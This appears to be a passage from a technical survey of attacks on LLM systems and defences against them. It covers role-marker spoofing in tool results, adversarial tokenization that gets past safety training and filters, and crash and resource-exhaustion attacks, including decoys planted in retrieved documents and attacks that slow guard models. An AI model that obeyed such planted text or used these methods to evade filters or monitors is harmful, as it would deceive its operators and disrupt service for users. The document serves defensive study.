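| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not reported | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |

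A ratio near 100% means the model treated the forged user about as well as the real one. Opus 5's figure is within the margin of error of 100%, so it isn't evidence that the model treats the forged user better.

These results look much worse than Opus 5's strong showing in the Gray Swan benchmark, but the attacker had more freedom than usual because Edelman and colleagues let it put any characters into a tool result. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format that escapes some characters, which makes a convincing imitation harder. With YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack failed on Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping can therefore help, but developers can't rely on it, and a tool that returns raw web text gives an attacker the same freedom as in the original test.

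### Why safe encoding helps in one study and not in the other

In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, safe encoding removed most of the attack's effect, but attacks by Edelman and colleagues succeeded nearly every time against models that already used it. These results are compatible because safe encoding removes only one of the cues a model uses to tell who is speaking. Injected text can still have the layout of a new message and the style of a user.

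The two teams also used different forgeries. Zhan and colleagues first tested one fixed forgery per family, written for control tokens. They then imitated an attacker who knows about safe encoding and tries 115 to 133 other spellings of the markers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of these succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an attack on an undefended server. Across the four models, safe encoding still lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points. On three of them, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose vectors lie close to those of the control tokens. Such a forgery need not resemble a template, so a person or a filter may not recognize it.

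The effect of forged role markers also depends on what other defenses are present. Yang and colleagues placed the same injected command in a user's message with no markers, with markers as ordinary text, and with markers as control tokens. They tested each version under a system prompt that only described the task and under one that also told the model to treat the user's message as data.

| Model and system prompt | No markers | Markers as text | Markers as control tokens |
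|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models, task only | 62.4% | 92.8% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, task only | 63.2% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with the warning | 3.7% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, with the warning | 0.0% | 23.3% | 99.0% |

Without the warning, the markers' appearance added an average of 30.4 points and the control tokens only 7.1 more. Llama followed the command almost every time it saw something that looked like a message boundary, so the control tokens could add little. With the warning, the control tokens added 48 points on Llama, close to what Zhan and colleagues found on that model. Safe encoding therefore seems to help most when the prompt or the model's training already stops plain injections. The warning did not usefully help gpt-oss-20b, where all three versions still succeeded at least 98% of the time.

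Training a model to resist only fake role markers or only misleading content may leave it exposed to the other. Edelman and colleagues asked models whether a given snippet had come from a tool. Some snippets had misleading content, while others sat between fake markers in random web text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong about the snippets with misleading content but was often misled by fake markers. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by content.

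They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed on every misleading snippet. The copy trained on misleading content handled every new example of it correctly, but still failed on every imitation of Qwen's own markers. The copy trained on fake markers handled all new fake markers correctly but did not improve on misleading content. This may help explain why models that resist many ordinary injections are still vulnerable to role spoofing.

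### Role probes as detectors

A server can always identify the true source of a message, even when the model classifies it incorrectly. Edelman and colleagues used this to build a detector that looks for a mismatch between the true source and the model's classification.

Asking two open-weight models who wrote a passage exposed every injection that had succeeded against them. But an attacker can add an instruction telling the model to say that everything came from a tool. With that instruction, the check caught none of the injections on Gemma 4 31B and 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

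The researchers then built a role probe like Ye and colleagues' to estimate, at each token, whether the model is treating the text as tool output. The software flags any part of a real tool result that the model appears to treat as a user's message. The probe detected every injection on both models, including those with the added instruction, and raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean conversations.

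The researchers trained the probe on correctly labelled messages filled with random tokens rather than on real conversations, so it could not learn what users or tools typically write. It did better than probes trained on examples of injections, and better than the best of more than 100 probes built by the earlier method, which used single messages instead of conversations.

The probe scores a tool result by its most suspicious token, so an attacker can't hide an injection by adding harmless text to lower the average. But a longer result gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm, as extra chunks do for a guard model. The probe detects only impersonation, so it would miss a command that the model correctly attributes to a web page but follows anyway. It also requires access to the model's internals. The tests used existing injections, and an attacker who could query the probe might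 find ways around it.

### Unusual ways of cutting ordinary words

Ordinary words have alternative encodings too. A tokenizer that splits "bookkeeping" into book | keeping may also have the tokens to encode it as book | keep | ing. Zhan and colleagues counted 90 ways to build Qwen3's opening marker from ordinary tokens. All 90 decode to the same characters, so checking the text can't distinguish them.

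The tokenizer normally encodes a given text the same way every time, and other encodings of that text rarely appear in a model's training. Models can often process them anyway. Zhan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its performance on text split into tokens at random. Safety training may carry over less well. In *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025), Geh and colleagues got past models' safety training by splitting a request into different tokens without changing its characters. This is a structural attack in the strictest sense, since encoding the same text the standard way would remove it.

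However, the attacker needs unusual access, because they have to submit token numbers directly. This is easy for a person running the model on their own computer but impossible through an interface that accepts only text. Someone who sends an email, for example, can't choose how the server splits it into tokens.

An attacker can still influence how an email is split into tokens by changing its characters. A misspelling, an added space or an invisible character can break a word that a safety filter would recognize into fragments it wouldn't. The main model may understand the sentence anyway, because its training data contains many typos.

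Filters are particularly vulnerable to unusual tokenization because they often use their own tokenizer and a much smaller model. A small spelling change may remove the token a filter learned to associate with attacks without changing how the main model interprets the text. *TokenBreak* (2025), by Schulz, Yeung and Evans, describes attacks of this kind on text classifiers. A filter's results on correctly spelled attacks are therefore weak evidence of how it handles altered ones, so developers should test it on both.

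Role markers can cause a similar mismatch. A string that the main model's tokenizer reserves may be plain text to the guard model, or the reverse. If the guard is a chat model, an email could contain the guard's markers and none of the main model's, so the server has to encode outside text safely for both.

### Control tokens that crash servers

Control tokens can also bring down the software that runs a model. In *Token Injection*, presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed that a short text prompt could do this on several popular servers.

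The cause is how these servers handle images and video. When a user attaches an image, the software puts a placeholder token in the text and stores the image's dimensions separately. If a user types the placeholder's written form without attaching anything, the tokenizer still produces the same token. vLLM counted the placeholders, looked up dimensions for each one, and failed because the list of dimensions was empty.

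One such request crashed the vLLM engine. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that in some installations the crashed process stayed down until someone restarted it. On Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, the first request corrupted the server's state and the second crashed a GPU process. On Ollama, which people often use to run models on their own computers, one request caused an out-of-bounds memory access. One server may handle hundreds of users, so a single message can interrupt service for all of them.

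This is a structural attack on availability that needs little computation and works with a short input, so a length limit would not stop it. It also doesn't require the model to follow an instruction. Encoding the same characters as ordinary tokens would prevent the crash.

The abstract of *Token Injection* (Black Hat, 2025) also mentions manipulating a model's output. The researchers built an automated tool to search for ways to read or alter other users' conversations, but it found none. They consider the question open because the tool had no access to the servers' internals.

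They had reported the crashes in July and August 2025. Their slides list these responses:

| Response | Recipient |
|---|---|
| Fixed | vLLM, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft |
| None | SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face's TGI, Ollama |
| "Not a vulnerability" | MLX |
| "Self-DoS" (the attacker disrupts only their own service) | Meta |

The slides' "fixed" entry for vLLM was premature. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026), a security advisory dated May 5, lists every version from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as vulnerable and rates the severity 6.5 out of 10. An operator who relied on the entry and kept an older version would have remained exposed. The other entries are about a year old, so operators of those servers should check the current release instead of relying on the table.

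### How the defences compare

The defences against forged markers and odd encodings work at different points, and some can undo each other.

| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tokenizer option | Control tokens declared special | Tool markers on many models; imitations in ordinary text |
| Complete safe encoding | All control tokens from outside text | Imitations in ordinary text |
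| Deleting or masking markers | Known spellings of markers | New spellings |
| Re-tokenizing from text | Unusual cuts submitted as token numbers | Misspellings; forged markers, if the tokenizer reserves them |
| Normalizing characters | Many lookalike and invisible characters | Imitations in normal characters |
| Role probes | Text that the model attributes to the wrong source | Injections that impersonate nobody |

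Nameless tokenization, the method of Yang and colleagues, is a complete form of safe encoding. The server keeps two ways of producing tokens. For messages and tool results, it uses a copy of the tokenizer with the table of reserved strings emptied. For the template, it inserts the control tokens' numbers directly. If *E* is the tokenizer for outside text and *C* the set of control tokens, then:

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t*

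No spelling can get around this, because the tokenizer for outside text cannot turn characters into a control token. Yang and colleagues tested this with 16,415 altered markers, including ones with invisible characters and unusual Unicode forms. With no defence, 27.3% produced a control token. The standard option reduced this to 5.1%, and nameless tokenization reduced it to zero.

The guarantee covers tokens, not the model's behaviour. The table shows average attack success with the system prompt that omits the warning. "Masking" replaces each marker with a neutral placeholder. Only two of the five models have a tool role that an attacker could forge.

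| Attack | No defence | Deleting markers | Masking | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 7.4% |

When the role markers were ordinary text instead of real control tokens, forged tool results became much less effective, mostly because of a large drop on one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. Forged system messages became more effective. One likely reason for the increase is that ordinary text leaves the command in the user message that the model is about to answer, while real control tokens put it in a separate, earlier message.

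Deleting markers did better against forged user messages, but it damages legitimate text, such as a log containing chat markers that a programmer wants help with. In a test where models had to copy, count or edit such markers, accuracy was 59.9% with nameless tokenization, 2.2% with deletion and 8.5% with no defence. Accuracy was low with no defence partly because a model that writes a real end marker ends its own answer. On ordinary tasks, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as before, and accuracy barely changed.

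Zhan and colleagues built a similar encoder that left 545 harmless AgentDojo tool results unchanged. They warn against bypassing the reserved table by calling the inner part of the tokenizer directly. This seems to work on English test strings, but it drops leading spaces and can delete emoji. Both designs need software that tracks which text came from outside.

That record has to last until the model runs. If a later component joins the safely encoded messages into one string and tokenizes it again, the forged markers become control tokens. Re-tokenizing from text defeats unusual token splits, but it can undo safe encoding unless the server uses the safe tokenizer both times. Normalization should come before safe encoding, because it can turn a lookalike marker into an exact one.

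Ding and colleagues report that almost no open-weight models use even the standard option, and that the serving software they tried would not start with it enabled. Operators cannot confirm from a configuration file or the text in a log that a forged marker is no longer encoded as a control token, so they should check the tokens that reach the model in the finished product.

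## Inputs that exhaust computing capacity

The control tokens in the previous section crash a server by triggering a bug, but most attacks on availability don't need a bug. They make the server do so much of its normal work that other users have to wait or the bill becomes very large. How well this works depends heavily on how the server shares its memory between users.

### Reading costs and writing costs

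Reading a request and writing the answer load a server in different ways. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, describe how the work of reading grows for an input of *L* tokens and a model that represents each token by *d* numbers. Leaving out constant factors, it is:

reading work ∼ *L* · *d*² + *L*² · *d*

The computation needed to apply the model's weights to each token grows in proportion to the input's length, while the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. An input of 1,000 tokens contains about 500,000 pairs and one of 100,000 contains about 5 billion, so 100 times as much text needs about 10,000 times as much computation for attention. In a short email, applying the weights takes up most of the computation, so doubling the text roughly doubles the total.

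Many servers process long inputs in chunks of perhaps 512 tokens and generate parts of other users' answers between chunks. This keeps one huge document from delaying other users, but the document still takes as much memory as it would without chunking.

Writing is slow for a different reason. For each new token, the processor has to fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory, and the fetching usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found that the time for one step roughly follows a simple rule:

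time per token ≈ KV cache in use / memory bandwidth + constant

The cache in use includes every running request, so one user's long answer slightly delays everybody else's next token.

### How many long requests fit on one card

In every layer, attention stores two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. That gives the size of the KV cache:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

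Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, according to *CompKV* (2026). At two bytes per number, each token takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes of key-value cache, or about 0.15 MB.

Wang and colleagues ran this model on an Nvidia card with 48 GB of memory and let the server use 90% of it, or 43.2 GB. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) lists the model at 8.2 billion parameters, so the weights take about 16.4 GB. The remaining 26.8 GB can hold roughly 180,000 tokens, or slightly fewer in practice because the server also uses some working memory.

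| Tokens per request, input and output | KV cache per request | Requests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 GB | 181 |
| 8,192 | 1.2 GB | 22 |
| 32,768 (the model's native maximum) | 4.8 GB | 5 |
| 131,072 (the extended maximum) | 19.3 GB | 1 |

An output token takes up as much memory as an input token, so a request with a 20-token prompt can grow during generation until five requests of its size fill the GPU's memory.

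### From sponge examples to runaway reasoning

Researchers were looking for inputs that waste computation before chatbots became common. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the work to a 2020 attack that forced neural networks onto the path that required the most computation, and to the sponge examples of Shumailov and colleagues (2021), which raised energy use and delay. Others soon applied the idea to translation systems. Small changes to a sentence delayed the token that marks the end of the translation, so the system kept writing until it reached its maximum length.

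Chatbots stop in the same way, so they have the same weakness. The Engorgio attack made outputs 2 to 13 times longer, but finding its prompts required access to a model's internals. The attacks in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) needed only the model's tokenizer and its answers. The stronger one trained a network to write short openings for the small model Phi-3. On average, Phi-3 then produced 2.7 times as many tokens as its context window holds, and in 46% of trials it was still generating text when the token budget ran out. However, the tests used Phi-3 as a plain text completer, and a chat template might make it stop sooner.

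Reasoning models are more vulnerable because they write out long reasoning before they answer. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to lengthen that reasoning in models that an attacker can only query. Another attack, called OverThink, plants decoy problems in text that the model retrieves. *OTora* (2026) extends this kind of attack to agents and also aims for the agent to finish its task correctly, so that an operator who checks only the results would see nothing wrong.

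Zhang and colleagues distinguish overthinking, where the model stays on topic and eventually stops, from unbounded drift, where it wanders off topic and may loop indefinitely. A repetition detector has a fair chance of catching drift but can easily miss overthinking, which may read like a thorough answer.

### Ordinary requests with enormous answers

An attacker may not need a search. In *BenchOverflow* (January 2026), Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid tested nine kinds of plainly worded request, such as asking for 1,200 trivia questions, the full text of an old book, or a poem that never ends. They sent 100 requests of each kind to nine models, four times each, and cut off every answer at 5,000 tokens.

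All nine models wrote longer answers to these requests than to ordinary questions from a public collection of conversations. The researchers stopped every answer at 5,000 tokens, so the full length of the longest ones is unknown. The requests that hit this limit most often either named a huge length or called for answers that use many tokens, such as thousands of numbers written out in words.

Refusals did not always keep the output short. Some models declined the request and then wrote thousands of tokens of explanation, or even part of what they had declined to write.

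This is one of the mixed cases from the first section, but the wording doesn't show that the sender is hostile. A teacher might really want 1,200 trivia questions. A filter for malicious text is therefore the wrong defense, and the operator has to decide the longest answer the product should give any user.

Feiglin and colleagues also tried adding a sentence that asked for a concise answer. It shortened most of the excessive outputs, though it did little against the token-heavy requests. The table shows its effect on ordinary questions, with another language model judging whether each answer was complete:

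| Model | Average tokens | With reminder | Full answers | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 | 1,365 | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 | 112 | 90.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 | 51 | 93.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 | 152 | 85.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 | 70 | 78.2% | 32.8% |

Most of the answers that were no longer complete were still partial rather than useless. Even so, a drop from 93.2% to 54.8% is a large loss for a measure that an attacker can try to get the model to ignore. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may balance length and completeness better.

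### Two servers, two very different results

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, report that a few requests a minute can cut a server's throughput to as little as 1% of normal. They searched for 20-token prompts that made commercial models write more than 4,000 tokens, which cost between about $0.02 and $0.44 per model in the cases they priced. They then attacked servers of their own. One ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four consumer graphics cards and received ten hostile requests a minute. Delays grew steadily, and after about 80 requests the memory ran out and many requests failed. (Their introduction describes a different test, with five requests a minute on 16 Ascend processors.)

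Wang and colleagues found almost no harm to other users in a similar situation. They sent Qwen3-8B a mix of normal requests and requests from LoopLLM, an earlier attack that prolongs output. When 50–75% of the requests were hostile, normal users waited about 3–5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each later token.

The main reason is continuous batching. A server runs many requests together, and with older, static batching the whole group had to wait for its longest answer. With continuous batching, the server admits a waiting request as soon as any running one finishes. An endless answer occupies one place, while short requests come and go in the others. If the server runs *B* requests at once, Wang and colleagues calculate that one hostile request adds on average at most:

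extra wait for the first token ≤ time to read the hostile input / *B*

With 16 places and a reading time of 100 milliseconds, that is about 6 milliseconds, however long the hostile output becomes. This assumes the server has spare places and memory. If long answers filled all 16 places, the next user would have to wait for one to finish.

Li and colleagues don't describe continuous batching on their servers. The first server used Hugging Face's Transformers library, and another used serving software that handled requests in order of arrival. The first server was also very slow. Even with answers capped at 256 tokens, it couldn't keep up with ten a minute, which is only 43 tokens a second. Sixteen answers at the pace implied by Wang and colleagues' measurements would total more than 200 tokens a second. The 1% figure is therefore realistic for someone running a model on a few old graphics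 cards, but it is weak evidence about large commercial services, which Li and colleagues did not stress-test for ethical reasons.

### When the memory is full

Continuous batching stops protecting other users once the KV cache fills the GPU's memory. vLLM, the serving software in Wang and colleagues' tests, admits requests in order of arrival by default. If the first request in the queue needs more memory than is free, every request behind it waits too, even those that would fit.

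Running requests take up more memory as they grow. When they need more than the GPU has, the server evicts one, usually the latest arrival, and has to process its whole text again later. A few extra tokens from an attacker can therefore force the server to reprocess thousands.

Wang and colleagues designed an attack that keeps a server in this state. The table shows the average wait for a normal user's first token, in seconds, along with the results for two earlier attacks that only prolong output:

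| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Wang and colleagues' strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 35.95 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 16.08 |

Under the strongest version of the attack, each later token also took two to five times as long as normal. The attacker's tokens cost less than a dollar per run.

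These results partly contradict Wang and colleagues' claim that the earlier attacks are largely ineffective. ExtendAttack alone raised the wait on the DeepSeek model from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds, with hundreds of evictions. Any attack that makes the model write enough can fill the memory, so the amount of memory remaining matters most.

Normal traffic uses some of that memory, and the attack cost about 40% less at busy times. When Wang and colleagues spread the model over eight cards, the same amount of hostile traffic no longer worked, but they did not test a larger amount.

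### Caps on length and time

An input cap is necessary against very long documents, but the operator also needs an output cap, because a 20-token prompt can produce a huge answer. On the slow server in *ThinkTrap*, an output cap of 1,024 tokens barely helped. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept the service stable, and that is too short for most uses.

Wang and colleagues' attack failed against Llama-3.1-8B with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and normal users waited no longer than usual. They attribute this limit to the model's own configuration. However, *CompKV* gives the model's native context length as 131,072 tokens, so the lower limit probably came from the server's settings. Operators can set such a limit themselves, and faster servers can handle a higher one.

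A single token cap rarely suits a whole product, since an email summary might need 500 tokens and a coding task 50,000. The cap should include hidden reasoning. An agent also needs a limit for the whole task, because it can call the model many times while staying within the cap on each call. OWASP also recommends limiting how many actions an agent can queue.

A timeout limits time instead of length. Each *ThinkTrap* prompt kept the slow server busy for around four minutes, so a one-minute limit would have ended most of that work early. But when a server is overloaded, a timeout can also cut off normal users. The average wait for the first token in the Qwen3-8B test was 36 seconds, so a 30-second timeout would have ended many users' requests before they received anything, and some would have tried again and added to the load. Starting the timeout when the model begins work avoids this. The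 server also has to stop computing when time runs out, not just close the connection.

### Limits counted in tokens

Under a limit of ten requests a minute, a customer could generate 2,000 tokens with 200-token answers or more than 300,000 with 32,768-token answers. Providers therefore count tokens too. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model. A customer who exceeds one gets an error that includes how long to wait before trying again. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* listed three standard tiers, Start, Build and Scale, with limits that increase at each tier.

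According to AWS's *Rate limits*, Anthropic's models on Amazon's cloud share limits within each model family, so customers don't get a new allowance by switching between versions of Claude Opus.

Output is harder to count because the server doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be. In October 2025, Anthropic estimated the output from the maximum length the customer had set, then corrected the count when the answer ended. If the server made no estimate, a customer could start many long answers before any of them counted toward the limit.

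Token counts still don't fully measure the load a request puts on a server. One document of 100,000 tokens uses the same allowance as 100 documents of 1,000 tokens, but requires about 100 times as much attention computation. Token counts also don't reflect how long a request occupies memory, which matters more when the server is already full.

### Budgets for each customer

An attacker can also open several accounts, in which case Wang and colleagues note that limits on each account only slow the attack. They recommend a quota on KV cache memory for each real customer, whom a provider might identify through payment details. If the quota is well below the server's total, no single customer can fill the memory.

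*Preserving Admission Responsibility in Multi-Tenant Large Language Model Prefix Caches* (2026) applies a similar principle to a shared cache that stores results for text that is likely to appear again. Its system, PrefixShield, counts pressure on the cache against the group of users causing it, but lets anyone borrow idle space. It doesn't address attackers who can create unlimited groups or attackers who only use up computation.

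### Fair scheduling and admission control

Fair scheduling makes long requests take turns. Li and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend processors, again with ten hostile requests a minute. The model could generate 1,024 tokens for each request before that request went to the back of the queue, and the service stayed up. They also tried a detector that ended answers with too many repeated four-token sequences. It worked for only a few dozen hostile prompts, and it lowered throughput from the start because it had to inspect every answer.

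The scheduler slowed down legitimate long answers, and Li and colleagues warn that several attackers at once could still congest the queue. They also describe the scheduler inconsistently, saying in one place that the server pauses a request and resumes it later, and in another that it ends the request at the limit and frees the memory. Ending the request would amount to an output cap, so the test may overstate the benefit of fair scheduling. Pausing alone either leaves the request's cache in memory or forces the server to move or rebuild it.

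A scheduler can divide capacity equally among requests or among customers. If it gives each request an equal turn, someone with 50 requests gets 50 turns. Scheduling by the number of tokens each customer has used avoids this, as long as the provider can tell customers apart.

Wang and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, changing the queue so that small requests can pass a large one that doesn't fit. This would remove most of the wait for a first token, but a legitimate long request might never get in, and attackers can send small requests too.

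Admission control limits new requests to keep the server's memory from filling. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) simulated a busy server that accepted every request it had room for at that moment, and compared it with one that accepted at most five new requests per step. With the limit, evictions fell from 2,232 to zero and average delay fell by 18.9%. Throughput rose by 28.3% because the server no longer had to repeat work lost to evictions.

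The server's future memory needs were easy to predict in that simulation because there was no attacker and the answers were only 100 to 250 tokens long. An attacker makes those needs unpredictable, but a server that reserves memory for long answers in advance has to turn new requests away sooner. SGLang, another serving program, reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens per request. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LoopLLM raised the average wait for Gemma on SGLang to 267 seconds, far longer than on vLLM. Admission control therefore works best with a tight output cap, which keeps the reservations small.

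### SHIELD and other detectors

A detector can try to reject a prompt that would use excessive computation before the main model runs. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) uses three checks in order. The first compares the prompt's meaning with that of known attacks, the second searches the prompt for pieces of known attacks, and the third uses a language model to judge it. If an attack gets through and causes a very long output, the system finds the part of the prompt responsible, adds it to the database of known attacks and improves the third check's instructions.

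The table gives F1 scores for prompts aimed at Llama 2. The perplexity filter rejects text that a language model assigns a low probability, and the harm filter is a language model without SHIELD's examples.

| Attack | Style | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent text | 36.51 | 87.57 | 100.00 |
| GCG-DoS | Nonsense | 96.07 | 96.86 | 99.85 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.77 | 81.34 | 95.32 |
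| RL-GOAL | Nonsense | 99.19 | 93.71 | 99.60 |

SHIELD's clearest advantage is on fluent text. On the other three, the much simpler perplexity filter did nearly as well or slightly better. Sivaroopan and colleagues did not test the everyday requests from *BenchOverflow*, and it is debatable whether a detector should flag these at all.

Speed is a bigger problem, because a harmless prompt has to pass all three checks, which take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds and together add nearly 1.8 seconds. In Wang and colleagues' tests, normal users of Qwen3-8B waited 0.15 seconds for a first token with no attack and 1.80 seconds during a LoopLLM attack. The hardware differs, but a detector this slow could delay every user about as much as that attack did. An operator could reserve the third check for new accounts or for users whose answers are often unusually long. The model that runs this check also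 needs a strict output cap, since an attacker could try to exhaust it too.

Other detectors monitor the answer as the model generates it. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) describes RADAR, which uses attention patterns to recognize uncontrolled reasoning and interrupt it. This could catch prompts that look harmless, but it requires access to the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues found that most methods for shortening reasoning are designed to save money on normal requests, and few were designed with attackers in mind.

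### An outage or a large bill

Long answers can harm a company in different ways, depending on who owns the hardware. If the company runs its own model, its hardware capacity is fixed, so excess load causes delays or an outage. If it pays a provider by the token, the provider may handle the load easily and bill the company for the extra tokens. Feiglin and colleagues use the security term "denial of wallet" for this second kind of harm.

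Wang and colleagues use a price of $1.50 per million output tokens as an example. At that price, an answer of 32,768 tokens costs about five cents, and ten such answers a minute cost roughly $700 a day. The attacker pays this when using their own API account, but the company pays when the attack goes through its public chatbot.

A spending limit caps the bill but can also cause an outage. When a customer reaches a limit they have set with Anthropic, further requests fail until access resumes or the customer raises the limit. One abusive user could therefore shut a chatbot down for everyone else. Giving each user a smaller budget makes this much harder. Anthropic also allows a separate limit for each workspace, so a company can keep its public chatbot from using up the money for its internal tools.

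## Attacks that use both routes, and what each defence covers

An attacker can also use wording to cause an overload. In the two attacks below, the attacker plants text in a document or web page, as in any indirect prompt injection, but the aim is to make the model write far more than its task requires. The planted text can be short, so a limit on input length won't stop it. Following it also involves no forbidden action, so permission rules won't block it.

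### OverThink plants a puzzle in a document

A company pays for a reasoning model's working notes even if its users never see them. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) exploits this by adding a decoy problem to material the model retrieves. The planted text is written to make the model solve the problem but leave the solution out of its answer. The user gets an ordinary answer to an ordinary question and may notice only a longer wait.

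A problem's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how long a model will spend on it. Across three models, a Sudoku puzzle took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models keep going when a task has many small steps they can check, because each failed check makes them try again.

The table shows some of the results for a general-purpose decoy, which an attacker can add to any document. FreshQA and SQuAD contain factual questions, and the other two sets require reasoning about a story.

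| Model and questions | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Correct, no attack | Correct, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, FreshQA | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| o1, SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, FreshQA | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
| GPT-5, SQuAD | 150 | 2,940 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7, murder mysteries | 670 | 1,810 | 80% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1, team allocation | 440 | 600 | 56% | 54% |

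The paper's headline figure is a 46-fold increase in reasoning tokens, for o1 on SQuAD. The ratio is that high mainly because the questions were easy, so o1 needed few tokens to answer them without the attack. Under attack, o1 wrote between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on all five sets of questions, so the decoy largely determined the token count. The absolute cost is more useful to an operator than the ratio. GPT-5's extra 3,050 tokens on a FreshQA question cost about three cents at $10 per million, or roughly $3,000 if the poisoned page turns up in 100,000 conversations. A decoy written to fit one particular page raised GPT-5's count much further, to 15,500.

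Accuracy usually changed by only a few points. The largest drop in the table was 14 points, for Claude 3.7, which is seven questions out of 50.

Coding agents are vulnerable too. Kumar and colleagues put decoy puzzles in skill files, which hold reusable instructions for an agent. Reasoning tokens rose 4.3-fold in OpenAI's Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in the open-source OpenCode, and every finished program still passed its tests. Reasoning tokens alone understate the extra computation, because agents also wrote extra files to solve the puzzles. Claude Code's output tokens rose from 2,495 to 10,545.

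Newer models are also vulnerable. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. The researchers conclude that models are becoming more vulnerable, but the older o1 wrote about twice as many tokens as GPT-5, so the trend does not hold for every model.

Three guard products, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, flagged none of the attacks. A puzzle is neither harmful content nor a command to misuse a tool, so this is unsurprising. Kumar and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning the documents first, using questions that took 540 reasoning tokens without an attack:

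| Defence | General decoy: tokens | General decoy: correct | Tailored decoy: tokens | Tailored decoy: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o removes irrelevant text | 3,030 | 0% | 450 | 30% (40% in the paper's text) |
| A model paraphrases the document | 250 | 50% | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed badly against the general decoy, presumably because GPT-4o kept the puzzle and removed the evidence. Paraphrasing did better. However, the accuracy figures are questionable. They are all multiples of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten questions, and the paper lists higher accuracy under an undefended attack (100%) than with no attack (60%).

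A more promising defence, which the researchers did not test, would set the amount of reasoning based on the user's question alone, before the model sees any outside text. CaMeL protects its plan in much the same way. This defence matters most for products that search large document collections. *CODE* (2026) targets such products with a related attack.

### From Shield to Target slows the guard model

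Some guard models give a quick score, while others write out an analysis before reaching a verdict. Developers increasingly use the second kind to approve each action an agent takes, and the agent has to wait for the verdict. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, showed that text the agent fetches can make that wait very long.

Puzzles barely lengthen a guard's analysis, because the guard is instructed to assess safety and so assesses the puzzle without solving it. On a guard running Claude 3.5 Haiku, OverThink's method made the analysis only 1.15 times as long, and none of the six earlier attacks the researchers tried exceeded 1.20. The researchers' own attack text resembles a safety review, with headings and items to assess. The guard treats these as part of its task and fills them in at length, which made the analysis 27.7 times as long.

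During an open model's longest analyses, its attention to headings it had already written rose to 9.6 times the usual level, and its uncertainty about the next token halved. Both changes are consistent with the model filling in a form, rereading its own headings and adding more of the same.

The researchers developed the text on one open guard model. It worked on that model and seven others, making their analyses 13 to 63 times as long. The eight models included Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 but none of the largest commercial models. This gap matters less for guards than it would for chatbots, since operators often choose small, cheap models as guards.

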